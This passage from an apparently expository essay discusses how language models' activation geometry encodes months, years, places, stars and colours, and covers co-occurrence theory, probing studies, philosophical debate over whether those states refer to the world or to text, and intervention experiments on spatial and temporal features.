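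The Wikipedia vectors for the years 1700 to 2020 follow the predicted curves closely, apart from kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about those years that the symmetry breaks down there.

These shapes explain why a linear probe can read dates off a curved arrangement. A probe succeeds if some weighted sum of the waves rises almost linearly with the date. On an open line, the slowest wave already does this, and with σ = 1 it accounts for about 95% of the variance in the date. On a loop, the sum has to drop abruptly where the end meets the beginning, so it takes more waves. For a loop of many equally spaced items, the formula that Karkada and colleagues derive implies an R² of 0.61 from the slowest frequency, 0.83 from the three slowest and 0.94 from the ten slowest. When they fitted probes to vectors for the years from 1900 to 2020, the error on the fitting data fell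 at about the predicted rate as the probes used more directions.

Smooth co-occurrence statistics are therefore enough to produce a high R² for dates, provided that the vectors keep the slow waves. Waves would also explain why Barenholtz's probes failed on continents that he left out of the fitting data. A sum of waves that approximates longitude over four continents need not continue as a ramp across the fifth. Karkada and colleagues did not test held-out continents, so this explanation is a conjecture.

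Geography has two dimensions, and real places are not evenly spaced, so the formulas no longer apply exactly. Karkada and colleagues instead built a table for the 48 contiguous US states, in which the association between two states falls off exponentially with the distance between their centres, and computed its eigenvectors numerically. The leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the country, and the later ones alternate over shorter distances. Vectors trained on Wikipedia show similar patterns, as do the activations of two Google models, the embedding model EmbeddingGemma and the language model Gemma 2 2B. The researchers judged this similarity by eye. They also chose the steepness of the decline by eye, but report that the patterns barely depend on it. The theory also predicts that a map needs more directions than a timeline, because the limit on a probe's squared error falls in proportion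 to 1/r for a line but only to 1/√r for a map, where r is the number of directions.

### A circle without the months

The months can form a circle without any data on how often two months appear together. Karkada and colleagues set every entry for a pair of months to zero, as if months occurred near each other as often as chance would predict, and built vectors of 1,000 numbers from the altered table. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between their vectors came close to the original month–month values, which were no longer in the table.

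The information survives in the months' associations with other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. In the four-season example, we can set all 16 entries between season words to zero and add four helper words, "ski", "blossom", "beach" and "harvest". We assume each helper is associated with the seasons and the other helpers just as its own season was in the original table. "Ski" then has an association of 1 with winter, 0.2 with spring and autumn, and −0.4 with summer.

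The two leading eigenvectors of the new 8 × 8 table have eigenvalue 2.27 and again place the seasons on a circle in calendar order, with a radius of 0.56 instead of 0.84. With ten such helpers for each season, the radius recovers to 0.77. If the vectors had enough dimensions for every eigenvector, they could reproduce the zeros exactly and the circle would vanish. Vectors with fewer dimensions drop the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. The zeros are among the details lost because they are a local irregularity in a pattern that all the other words share.

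The same thing happens on a larger scale in the Wikipedia data, where the researchers altered 144 of the 625 million entries in a table of 25,000 rows and columns. They also built vectors from only the 12 months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with zeros between the months, and the circle reappeared. When they used the number words from "one" to "seventeen" as helpers instead, the months came out in no clear order. Adding more helpers reduced the error, and seasonal words reduced it faster than random ones. The researchers picked the seasonal words by how strongly their vectors aligned with those of the months, so it is unsurprising that these words helped, but it is informative that ten were enough to recover the circle.

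Karkada and colleagues explain this robustness with a *latent variable*, a quantity that affects the words without appearing in the text as a word. Here it is the time of year, t, that a passage concerns. Each seasonal word i has its own peak time tᵢ, and its probability rises and falls around that peak:

P(i | t) = P(i) · (1 + g(t − tᵢ))

The function g is positive near zero and negative far from it, and it averages to zero over the year. The model assumes that words depend on each other only through t. In a simplified case, the year has a cold half and a warm half. "Ski" and "December" are each 1.5 times as common as usual in the cold half and 0.5 times as common in the warm half, and "beach" is the reverse. "Ski" and "December" then co-occur ½(1.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1.25 times as often as they would by chance, and "ski" and "beach" co-occur ½(1.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5) = 0.75 times as often.

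When peaks are spread evenly over the year, averaging over t gives associations that depend only on the interval between two words' peaks. The season's influence on vocabulary therefore produces the symmetry that the theory began by assuming. The largest eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, whereas altering the entries for 12 months is a disturbance of fixed size, so the disturbance becomes negligible with enough seasonal words. Karkada and colleagues show that the circle also survives in a version of the model where words have other attributes, such as gender or number.

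Latent semantic analysis used each city's associations with the whole vocabulary, while the web test used only how often city names appeared together. This may be why Louwerse and Zwaan could locate cities about as well from newspapers as from a web corpus 250,000 times larger. Because the geometry draws on associations with many words, it doesn't depend on a few explicit statements, such as "February comes after January", that a model could have memorized. An explanation from text statistics does not by itself exclude one that involves the world, since "ski" is common in texts about winter partly because people ski in winter.

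### Large models and the word "May"

The mathematical results concern word embeddings, which are trained only on pairwise co-occurrence. A transformer also learns from word order and longer contexts, so its geometry could have been very different. Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and "In the year 1776" and recorded the activation at the last token. The months formed a circle and the years a rippled curve, much as the theory predicts. They fitted the steepness of the decline to the corpus and not to the model's activations, so the similarity in shape is a real prediction, but they show it only in plots and do not measure how closely the shapes match.

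The theory predicts the relative sizes of the waves better than their absolute sizes. Its simplest version assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but the real table has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive. Gemma 2 2B's activations for years also depart from the theory because the model splits numbers into single digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 end with the same tokens and have more similar activations than their dates would suggest. For the US states, the researchers left out the model's leading direction because it mostly separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest.

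The word "May" shows the effect of context. In static embeddings, one vector represents both the month and the verb, and it falls well off the circle. When Gemma received only the names of the months, the activation for "May" also stayed out of place through all the layers. When the names followed "The month of the year is", the distortion faded over the layers. Pairwise statistics cannot explain this difference, because they are the same in both cases. The circle's general shape may come from co-occurrence, but where the model places a particular "May" also depends on the prompt.

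In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) measured the average attention, over a corpus, that each type of token gives to each other type. They used these averages, together with the model's other weights, to predict how a token's mean activation changes from layer to layer. In models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B, the predictions followed the actual changes. Predictions from co-occurrence counts were worse, even though the counts correlate strongly with the attention averages. Adler and colleagues think this correlation is why co-occurrence appears to influence the geometry of real models so much.

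They also replaced the attention in Pythia models of three sizes with its averages at different stages of training. Early in training, this did not change the models' accuracy at predicting text. It began to reduce accuracy around the point when the models learned to continue patterns from earlier in the same text, and the loss grew with further training. A transformer early in training therefore behaves much like a system of fixed word associations, but it later develops computations that such averages do not capture.

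Earlier in 2026, Aleksandr Berdnikov and Yevgeny Liokumovich reported that language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. If the similarity between two objects depends only on the angle between them in the sky, the theory predicts waves on a sphere, called spherical harmonics. The slowest waves should form the sphere itself, and faster ones should appear in additional directions. Storan and colleagues found this order in five of seven models, including Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters.

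The faster waves are a good test because a model that stored only three coordinates for each star would not have them. But any process that made similarity depend smoothly on angle would yield the same waves, so they do not show that co-occurrence produced the arrangement. Similarity also depended only partly on angle, since averaging the similarities within 10° steps of angular separation accounted for 49% of their variance.

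Storan and colleagues looked for this pattern in astronomy books. Their 17-million-word general sample showed no relation between co-occurrence and position in the sky, presumably because words like "Aries" and "Hercules" mostly occur there in other senses. Four of the 24 astronomy books showed the relation. Vectors from those four books, which total 131,000 words, matched the true positions with an average cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled positions and 0.92 for Mistral. Because the researchers selected these books for showing the relation, the result is evidence that some texts contain the sky's layout, but not that ordinary text does. They estimated from simulations that 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would bring the vectors up to Mistral's level, and a model of that size could plausibly have been trained on that much.

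Months, chords and stars are favourable cases because they have a symmetry that Storan and colleagues expect many families of words to lack. Hierarchies, for example, lack it because "animal", "bird" and "robin" are not evenly spaced along any dimension. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends the account to hierarchies by relating the eigenvalues of the co-occurrence table to an ordering from broad categories to narrow ones.

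## What the geometry inherits from the people who wrote the text

Co-occurrence statistics can put the months on a circle and the American states on a rough map, but the statistics come from people writing about what they have experienced, read or heard. A model's geometry could resemble the world, what people perceive and believe about the world, or what they write about it. These usually agree, so most matches don't show which one the geometry resembles, and the cases where they disagree are more useful.

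### A chain of partial matches

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, describe how patterns in the world reach a language model. Things occur together in patterns, people experience those patterns, their experience shapes what they write, and training turns patterns of words into vectors. People also write about places they know only by hearsay, so this account has to include belief as well as perception.

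If every link preserved relations exactly, the whole chain would too. For example, if activations correspond to descriptions, descriptions to beliefs and beliefs to cities, and "further west" matches some relation at every step, then that relation is preserved from activations to cities. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that networks trained on text, images and other data are converging on one statistical model of reality. The formal argument for it relies on a similar idealization, that every kind of data records events in the world one-to-one. The same events would then occur together in images as in text. Ramidi and Scharp object that plenty of writing does not record observations at all.

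Real links are partial, and partial matches need not add up. Let r be the correlation between similarities in the world and similarities in the text, and s the correlation between similarities in the text and in the model. The correlation between the world and the model can then lie anywhere in this range:

rs ± √((1 − r²)(1 − s²))

If r and s are both 0.7, the correlation can be anywhere from −0.02 to 1. If both are 0.9, it is at least 0.62, but adding a third link of 0.9 lowers that minimum to 0.22.

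A match between feature geometry and the world can disappear. Suppose that a corpus makes two cities look similar if they are close together and also if they share an industry, and that both count equally.

| Pair | Closeness on the map | Shared industry | Similarity in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Jose and San Francisco | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| San Jose and Fresno | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| San Jose and Seattle | −1 | 1 | 0 |
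| San Jose and Miami | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The last column correlates at 0.71 with each of the other two. A model that had learned only the industries would correlate at 0.71 with the text, which correlates at 0.71 with the map, but the model would not correlate with the map at all.

These limits matter when researchers measure one link and draw conclusions about another. GPT-4's colour ratings correlate at 0.77 with those of people with typical vision. This guarantees a positive correlation between GPT-4's ratings and how similarly the surfaces reflect light only if people's ratings correlate with that similarity at more than 0.64. Probes for places avoid this problem because they compare activations with coordinates directly. If the probe has not supplied the geography, a good score shows that the text contained that information, since a text-only model has no other source. The score does not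 show whether the model's representation matches the world or the writers' descriptions of it when the two disagree.

### The map of Middle-earth

In *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, Louwerse and Benesh (2012) tested the idea behind the newspaper study on the fictional Middle-earth. They found that how often its cities occur together in J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings* predicted the cities' longitude and latitude on the map. They also asked people to estimate where the cities are. People who had read the texts and people who had memorized a map gave very similar estimates, though the word counts predicted the readers' estimates better than the map group's.

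When text describes an invented country, the chain begins with an author's idea of the place, so the geometry matches the author's map but no real territory. It can be distinguished from a geometry that fits the globe by checking an atlas, but not from the statistics of the text, which arise in the same way in both cases. Ramidi and Scharp make a similar point about dragons. The vector for "dragon" lies near those for "serpent" and "monster" in English, and its Portuguese counterpart has the corresponding neighbours, although there are no real dragons for speakers of either language to describe.

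Middle-earth is consistent with the distal reading. A reader who pictures Mordor in the far west is mistaken about Mordor, not about the word "Mordor", so a map of a fictional place can have content that goes beyond words. But the case does undermine the idea that map-like structure is enough to connect a state to a real place. Rome differs from Minas Tirith, a city in Tolkien's books, because Rome affected the people who wrote about it.

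### Mistakes that models share with people

Real geography is a subtler test because people make systematic mistakes about it. In 1978 the psychologists Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe asked people in San Diego for the direction to Reno, Nevada. Most said north-east, but Reno is to the north-west. The usual explanation is that people remember where the states are and infer where the cities are from that. Nevada is mostly east of California, so they assume Reno is east of San Diego. People also wrongly place Toronto north of Portland, Oregon, because Canada is north of the United States, and they place southern Europe too far south relative to American cities.

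*Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models* (Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf, 2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B 14 questions of this kind, ten times each. In seven of them, the larger region suggested the wrong answer.

| Model | Region misleading | Region not misleading |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 33% | 86% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16% | 86% |
| Llama-2-70B | 7% | 89% |

All three models always got the direction from Rome to Philadelphia wrong. Philadelphia is slightly further south than Rome. They always got Lisbon and New York right, where the common belief that Europe lies further south happens to be true.

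The long-distance questions are ambiguous, however. On a globe, the shortest route from Rome to Philadelphia starts north-west, and the shortest route from Portland to Toronto starts slightly north of east, so the "mistaken" answers are correct in one sense. Many of the misleading questions also involve cities almost due east or west of each other, where a small error can change the answer. The best evidence comes from three questions about cities in different American states, including San Diego and Reno. The models answered only 39% of these correctly, but they were always right about Minneapolis and Chicago, where the relative positions of the states match those of the cities.

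*GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026) repeated the test with 22 questions. Adding each city's coordinates to the prompt raised accuracy from 70% to 100% on questions where states or countries mislead, and from 50% to 100% on questions like the one about Rome. The model could then compare the numbers, so the improvement doesn't show that it had a better map. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 gave the correct coordinates for Portland and Toronto but still got the direction wrong, so a model can have the right facts and not use them.

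Models could learn people's geographic mistakes from text, or they could make the same mistakes independently. Fulman and colleagues suggest that human misconceptions may enter the training text, either directly or through simplified descriptions. Barenholtz found that Llama-2's activations locate places by country far better than they order places within a country. A system that represents regions clearly but cities only vaguely will tend to wrongly put Reno east of San Diego, for the same reason that people do.

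Distortions that differ between groups of people would be a better test. Louwerse and Zwaan describe a study in which Texans misjudged the location of Mexican cities considerably more than Albertans did. If models inherit such errors from writers, a model trained on Texan writing should misplace Mexico further than one trained on Albertan writing. If the errors come from storing places by region, the two models should misplace it about equally.

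The evidence that writers' attention affects what models learn is stronger. Truong and colleagues gave 14 models the coordinates of cities and asked for their names. The models were right 14.7% of the time in North America and 2.6% of the time in South Asia. Performance varied much less by region on calculations with bare coordinates, such as the distance between two points, so the gap probably comes from what the models have read about each region. Models also tended to choose famous places, for example taking "Rye" to be the English town when the question was about Rye in Australia.

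These results do not settle whether a model's states are about places or about texts, since a distorted map could be a poor map of the world or an accurate record of how people write. In addition, the tests measured answers to questions, which may depend on something other than the arrangement a probe finds in the activations.

### Colour without sight

People who have been blind from birth learn about colour largely from what others say, much as a text-only model does. *Knowledge of Animal Appearance among Sighted and Blind Adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared how blind and sighted people ordered or sorted animals by size, height, shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups agreed substantially on everything except colour. Yet colour was the feature that sighted people found easiest to put into words, so blind people should have done best on it if they learned mainly by remembering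 remarks such as "elephants are grey". Kim, Elli and Bedny concluded that the blind participants often inferred an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives.

A second study from the same group, *Shared Understanding of Color among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2021), found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow. But the two groups reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both thought two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to share a colour than two cars, and gave similar explanations. Blind people had learned more from conversation about why things have their colours than about which colours they have.

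Language can therefore give someone a structured understanding of a property they have never perceived. We don't conclude that blind people's beliefs about colour are really about colour words. But a blind person has handled bananas, knows that sighted people can tell them apart at a distance, and can ask questions about them. They learn only the banana's colour second-hand, whereas a text-only model learns everything about it that way.

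Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Without Grounding Recover Non-Sensorimotor but Not Sensorimotor Features of Human Concepts*, compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from language models to find out what models miss when they learn about the world only from text. Some scales were non-sensory, such as how emotionally arousing a word is. Others concerned the senses, such as how strongly people experience the thing by smell or touch, or movement, such as which parts of the body they use to act on it. The models matched people best on the non-sensory scales, less well on the sensory ones and worst on those concerning movement. Models also trained on images came closer to people on visual features.

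That last result suggests that at least some of the loss occurs when people put experience into writing. People seldom describe what everyone already knows by feel, such as how the hand closes on a cup. But the study, like the tests with cities, compared answers rather than activations, so a model's geometry might contain more sensory information than its ratings show.

### Whether the text competes with the world

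The textual reading is appealing largely because word statistics are enough to produce the geometry. But those statistics have causes too. Søgaard points out that words used together tend to refer to things that occur together in our experience. For example, someone describing a hiking trip will probably mention mountains, trails and camping. Ramidi and Scharp go further, saying that the patterns among things cause the patterns among words, through the people who experience those things and then write.

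Karkada and colleagues' account of the months makes this argument exact. In their model, the season is a *common cause* of words such as "ski" and "December", and nothing else links them. The season explains the statistics, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two explains the circle.

Text can carry all of the world's influence on a model without being what the model's features are about. A defender of the textual reading can reply that if we hold the corpus fixed, changing the world makes no difference to the model, whereas changing the corpus does, as Middle-earth shows. This is true, but the same reasoning would imply that a person's visual states are about her retinas. If we hold fixed the light that reaches them, changing the scene makes no difference to her visual system, yet her visual states are about the scene.

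The same point also limits the argument for the distal reading. A smoke alarm responds to fire by way of smoke. The causal chain includes both, so it doesn't determine which one the alarm represents. Similarly, because both the season and writers' beliefs about it helped to cause the circle of months, the season's causal role isn't enough to show that the circle is about the season.

Better evidence for the distal reading is that many different word patterns produce the same geometry. When Karkada and colleagues removed the direct associations between months, the circle still emerged from the months' associations with words such as "ski" and "beach". No single word pattern was essential. The patterns had the time of year in common, but they also shared the writers' point of view. People ski in December in Vermont and in July in Australia. If most of the corpus comes from the Northern Hemisphere,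 the circle puts "December" close to "ski" partly because of where the writers live and partly because of the Earth's tilt.

Researchers could give a model passages set in Sydney and check whether the activation for "December" moves towards those for summer words. If it does, the model represents the season in the passage. If "December" stays close to "ski" whatever the setting, the model has learned only the associations of northern writers.

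The common-cause argument has also led to comparisons with systems that did not learn from text. In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues fitted a rotation that maps a vision model's vectors for images onto a language model's vectors for words. For new concepts, the correct word was among the nearest 100 of 79,059 candidates up to 64% of the time, compared with 0.15% by chance. They argue that "the only common source of bias is the world", but people also chose what to photograph, and a camera records only the wavelengths that people can see. People had also sorted the training images for the best-scoring vision models into named categories, although models trained without such labels still matched far better than chance. Brain recordings are even less independent of people. In *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response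 Measurements*, Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2023) matched language models to scans of people reading or listening to stories, including a *Harry Potter* book. The right word was among the ten nearest up to about 25% of the time, compared with about 6% for FastText on one of the two sets of scans. Because the scans recorded people processing language, the match shows a resemblance to readers.

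The common-cause argument is strongest where the writing follows the world closely. It explains why the months form a circle and why Norwegian cities lie near one another. But the same geometry can also include features that come from the writers, which the argument does not explain. For example, colour words that occur in fixed phrases like "Red Army" fit poorly, and the timeline has kinks at the two world wars.

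### Borrowed content

Even if the causal chain begins with the season or the city itself, philosophers disagree about what makes the model's state about it. Some hold that the structural resemblance does, and others that the model borrows its content from the people who wrote the text.

Søgaard defends grounding by structure. He rejects Newman's objection for much the same reasons as Isaac, and he thinks language models meet Shea's conditions for exploiting a correspondence, since they use relations between vectors to draw inferences. One of those conditions is that the correspondence must explain the model's success. Søgaard supports this with studies in which models that more closely matched the structure of other languages or knowledge bases also performed better. This is weak evidence, because better training might improve both the match and performance without either causing the other.

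Ramidi and Scharp also use structure to answer the octopus argument. They imagine giving O, the octopus on the cable, a camera. O could compute vectors for its pictures, look for the transformation that best aligns them with its word vectors, and so learn what "coconut" refers to. This might work, but an octopus with a camera is no longer limited to form. Bender and Koller never denied that a learner with access to something beyond text could connect the text to it.

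The alternative starts from the philosopher Saul Kripke's argument that a name refers to its bearer because of a chain of use that goes back to when someone first gave the name. People can refer to Aristotle even if most of what they believe about him is false. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever applied this kind of theory to AI systems, and Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied it to language models. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald claim more cautiously that a model's text can be "derivatively meaningful" because the model copies its words from meaningful text. On such views, even if the model's geometry is wildly wrong, "Lisbon" in its output can refer to Lisbon because the people who wrote the training text used the word for Lisbon.

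Søgaard objects that this sets too low a bar for understanding. A model that had learned only that full stops often precede capital letters would be linked to the writers in the same way as a much better model. He also imagines two models trained on the same text from different random starting points. Both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", but one relies on "slams" and the other on "Benny". Their links to the writers are identical, yet only the first has learned anything sensible about doors. These are good objections to the claim that a chain of use is sufficient for understanding, but weaker objections to the claim that it is sufficient for reference, since Kripke argued that people can refer to things they understand badly.

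Søgaard concludes that both sources matter. He suggests that structure naturally fixes some concepts, such as colours, and that chains of use more naturally fix proper names. This is awkward for the best-known evidence, because city names are proper names, so the map in a model's activations would not be what connects its state for "Lisbon" to Lisbon.

The map could still determine what the model gets right or wrong about the city. The chain of use would determine which place the state concerns, and the geometry would determine where the model locates that place. This would also solve the problem of the circle of months, where structure alone allows 24 ways of assigning the labels. The word "April" would select the month, and the circle would place it between March and May.

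It is unclear whether a model can join a chain of use. Kripke required that someone who learns a name intend to use it for the same thing as the people he learned it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor. A text-only model has learned to continue other people's uses of "Lisbon", which resembles deferring to them, but it is doubtful that this counts as an intention. The theories also mainly concern words, so applying them to activations requires a further argument that an activation inherits the reference of the word that produced it.

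People borrow much of their content from others, so borrowing doesn't by itself show that a model's content isn't its own. Louwerse and Zwaan list four ways of learning where places are: moving around, looking at maps and other still images, watching films, and verbal description. They think it plausible that text supplies a significant part of what people know about large regions, which few people explore on foot. Most people who have beliefs about Reno have never been there, but their beliefs are still about Reno. If getting information through other people's words made a state merely textual, much of what people know about geography and nearly all of what they know about history would be merely textual too.

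The comparison with testimony answers the claim that second-hand information cannot be about the world, but it does not show that a system could get all its information second-hand. Someone who reads that Reno is north of Las Vegas already knows from walking around what it means for one place to be farther away than another, and she knows which way north is or how to find out. She can also go to Reno and discover that she was wrong. A text-only model has learned "north" and "far" from the same texts as "Reno".

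Whether this difference matters depends on who needs first-hand contact with the world. If each thinker needs some of its own, a text-only model's states fall short however well its geometry matches the globe. If it is enough that someone earlier in the chain had it, the model can get it through the writers, and even O can get some through the islanders, who have seen coconuts.

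## Interventions on spatial, temporal and colour features

A resemblance can help determine what a model's states are about only if the model's later processing depends on that resemblance. Probes cannot test this condition, which is called causal sensitivity.

Suppose an activation contains two numbers that both rise with a city's latitude, and later layers use only the first. A probe fitted to the second number would predict latitude well, but changing that number would not affect the model's output.

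Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2's activations for the days of the week and the months form circles in calendar order. When they gave it prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", it got 8 of 49 questions about days right and 10 of 144 about months, while random guessing would average 7 and 12. GPT-2 can't use the circles for calendar arithmetic, although it may use them for something else.

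Interventions directly test whether a model uses a feature. Researchers run the model on a prompt, change the activation at a chosen layer and token, and let the remaining layers run. They can set part of the activation to zero or to its average (*ablation*), replace that part with its value from another prompt (*patching*), or add a multiple of a chosen vector (*steering*). They then compare the output with that of an unaltered run. They also need a control, because a large enough change in almost any direction will disturb the output.

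### One neuron at a time

Each layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward network with thousands of *neurons*. Each neuron computes one number from the activation, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result back to the activation. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for neurons in the Llama-2 models whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as their probes for location or date. One neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books.

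To test this neuron, they used prompts about one famous song, one film and one book that ended "was written in 19", so that the next token would give the decade. They fixed the neuron at each of a range of values on every token and tracked the probabilities of the five most likely next tokens. Changing the neuron's value could change the predicted decade for all three works. They repeated the test on nine other neurons from the same layer for comparison.

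The result comes from only three prompts and does not show that the neuron specifically controls dates. A neuron that responded to recent pop culture would also correlate with release dates, and raising its activation would also favour recent decades.

In a second experiment, Gurnee and Tegmark set single neurons to zero while Llama-2-7B processed Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, they listed the ten passages where the model's loss on the next token increased most. Zeroing one space neuron mainly hurt predictions about climate. After "tropical savanna climate (Köppen", the loss on the correct continuation, a code for a climate type, rose by 2.1, so its probability fell to about an eighth of its previous value. For another space neuron, five of the ten passages continued with "Europe", as in "one of the oldest cities in Europe".

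The two time neurons mostly affected the titles of songs and albums. Of the ten passages for the neuron that had shifted decades, only two involved a digit in a date. These lists are suggestive, but any neuron has ten worst passages, and the paper doesn't report the average effect or compare these neurons with ones unrelated to space or time. Gurnee and Tegmark call the existence of such neurons very strong evidence that the model uses spatial and temporal features. The experiments show only that a few neurons aligned with the probes affect some predictions about places and dates.

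### Pushing a city across the map

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, changed whole activations instead of single neurons. They used two text-only models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, each with fewer than two billion parameters. After fitting probes that predict a city's coordinates from its activation h, they moved the activation in repeated steps:

h ← h − ∂L/∂h

L is the error between the probe's predicted location and a target location. Each step moves the activation in the direction that reduces this error fastest. Reversing the sign of the step moves the probe's prediction away from the target.

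The researchers first trained a separate classifier to predict a city's country from the model's last layer. The classifier became more accurate when they moved activations in an earlier layer towards the city's true coordinates, and less accurate when they moved them away. Random changes made no difference. This shows that the later layers carry the change through to the last layer, but the classifier is not part of the model.

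The second test examined GPT-Neo's own output. Chen and colleagues gave it prompts of the form "[city] is located in the country of" and altered the activation of the city's name in layer 12. Moving the activation towards the true coordinates for 80 steps raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while moving it away reduced accuracy almost to zero. They suggest that GPT-Neo was already close to its best possible accuracy, so only removing spatial information had much effect.

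Step size could also explain the asymmetry. With a squared-error loss, the steps shrink as the probe's prediction approaches the target and grow as it moves away, so 80 steps in the wrong direction could carry the activation far outside its normal range. The model might then fail for reasons unrelated to geography. Chen and colleagues describe no random control for this test, so the collapse is weak evidence that GPT-Neo uses location.

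Their most map-like result came from the classifier, where the scores for nearby countries changed together. When they pushed the activation for Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, though not by enough to change the classifier's answer.

But a model with no map could behave the same way. The earlier toy model had one number each for Norway, Italy and Kenya, and its latitude probe had weights of 62, 43 and 0. Suppose later layers name the country with the largest number. We can raise the probe's latitude for Nairobi by adding t × (62, 43, 0), a multiple of the probe's weights, to Nairobi's representation.

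| Size of push, t | Activation | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 1) | Kenya |
| 0.01 | (0.62, 0.43, 1) | Kenya |
| 0.02 | (1.24, 0.86, 1) | Norway |

Pushing north in the toy model raises the scores of both northern countries and eventually changes the answer, although the model contains only three unrelated labels. The geography comes from the probe, as it did when the probe predicted latitudes. Someone travelling north from Kenya would reach Italy's latitude before Norway's, but the toy model never answers Italy, however large the push. Recording which country a model names as the push grows would therefore help to distinguish a map from a set of labels.

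### Later births and larger towns

In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) studied six properties, including birth year, population and latitude. They asked Llama-2-13B about 1,000 well-known people or places for each property, recorded its answers, and looked for a few directions in the activations that varied with those answers. Because they fitted the directions to the model's answers rather than the true values, a direction can reflect the model's mistakes as well as its knowledge. Seven directions were enough to predict its answers about birth years with an R² of 0.91. The directions no longer predicted the answers when the answers were shuffled or the activations were random.

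They intervened by adding a multiple of one direction to the activation for a name and asking the question again. The table shows two of their examples, each using the direction most closely related to the answers. Zittau is a town in Germany.

| Edit weight | Karl Popper's year of birth | Population of Zittau |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1941 | 7.5 billion |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 7.5 billion |
| 0.3 | 1929 | 1.3 billion |
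| 0 (unedited) | 1902 | 40,000 |
| −0.3 | 1883 | 25,000 |
| −1.0 | 1815 | 12,000 |

The answers pass through intermediate values in mostly the right order, unlike the toy model's answers, although weights from −0.4 to −0.7 put Popper's birth in 1619. The distances are not preserved. The answer for Zittau's population jumps from 40,000 to 1.3 billion and then to 7.5 billion, roughly the populations of China and the world. The edit seems to make the answer larger, and the model then gives a large population that people often write about.

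Heinzerling and Inui scored the edits with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the answers always rise with the edit weight. For Popper, the scores for the six leading directions ranged from 0.39 to 0.98. Heinzerling and Inui claim only that the representation is *monotonic*, meaning that moving one way along it always raises the answer or always lowers it. This supports sensitivity to order, because the answer depends on how far along the direction an activation lies, but it does not support a scale on which equal steps stand for equal numbers of years.

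### From a country to its capital

A relation can also hold between two names, such as a country and its capital. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) studies how GPT-2 Medium gets from one to the other. It applies the model's final output step to the activation in each layer, which shows the word the model would write if it stopped there. When the prompt asks for the capital of Poland, the most likely word after layer 18 is "Poland". The feed-forward network in layer 19 then adds a vector, and the most likely word becomes "Warsaw".

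They saved vectors like this one from a single prompt and used them to replace the output of the feed-forward networks in layers 18 to 23 on unrelated text. One input repeated "table mug free China", so the model would normally continue with "China". Nothing in this input refers to capital cities. With the saved vectors in place, "Beijing" became the most likely next word.

Across countries and territories, the replacement moved the correct capital from about 10th to about 3rd in the model's ranking, and made it the top word in 21.3% of cases. For the capitals of US states, the average rank improved from about 17th to 4th. The replacement had no real effect for about 37% of countries and 20% of states. Merullo and colleagues think GPT-2 had not formed a strong association between some countries and their capitals, perhaps because people seldom mention them. Occasionally the replacement produced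 the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, continued "When you think of Netherlands, you think of" with "Amsterdam" when a country-to-capital vector was added.

The difference between the vectors for a country and its capital has an effect here, and roughly the same difference works for many pairs. This systematic effect is closer to what Shea requires than the effect of changing one activation. But the relation pairs names and isn't spatial. People write "Paris, the capital of France" often enough for a model to learn the pairing from text without any geography. Merullo and colleagues also found the mechanism only for relations that pair each item with exactly one other, so their result does not show how a model might represent "north of" or "near".

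### Moving a day around its circle

Engels and colleagues intervened on the circles they had found. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B could do the calendar sums reasonably well, unlike GPT-2. Mistral correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama correctly answered 29 and 143.

For the days of the week, they fitted a probe that maps the activation for day k to the point (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7), which places the seven days evenly around a circle. They then moved one day's activation to another day's point and set everything outside the plane of the circle to its average over all the prompts, so that only the position on the circle carried information about the day.

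If the circle carries the information the model needs, moving Monday's point on it to Thursday's should change the answer to "Two days from Monday" from Wednesday to Saturday. In the early layers, this intervention shifted the models' scores towards the new answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with Thursday's. It usually worked better than swapping only the five directions along which the activations varied most. That comparison is not quite fair, because the five-direction swap left information about the original day in the rest of the activation. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the prompt's last token.

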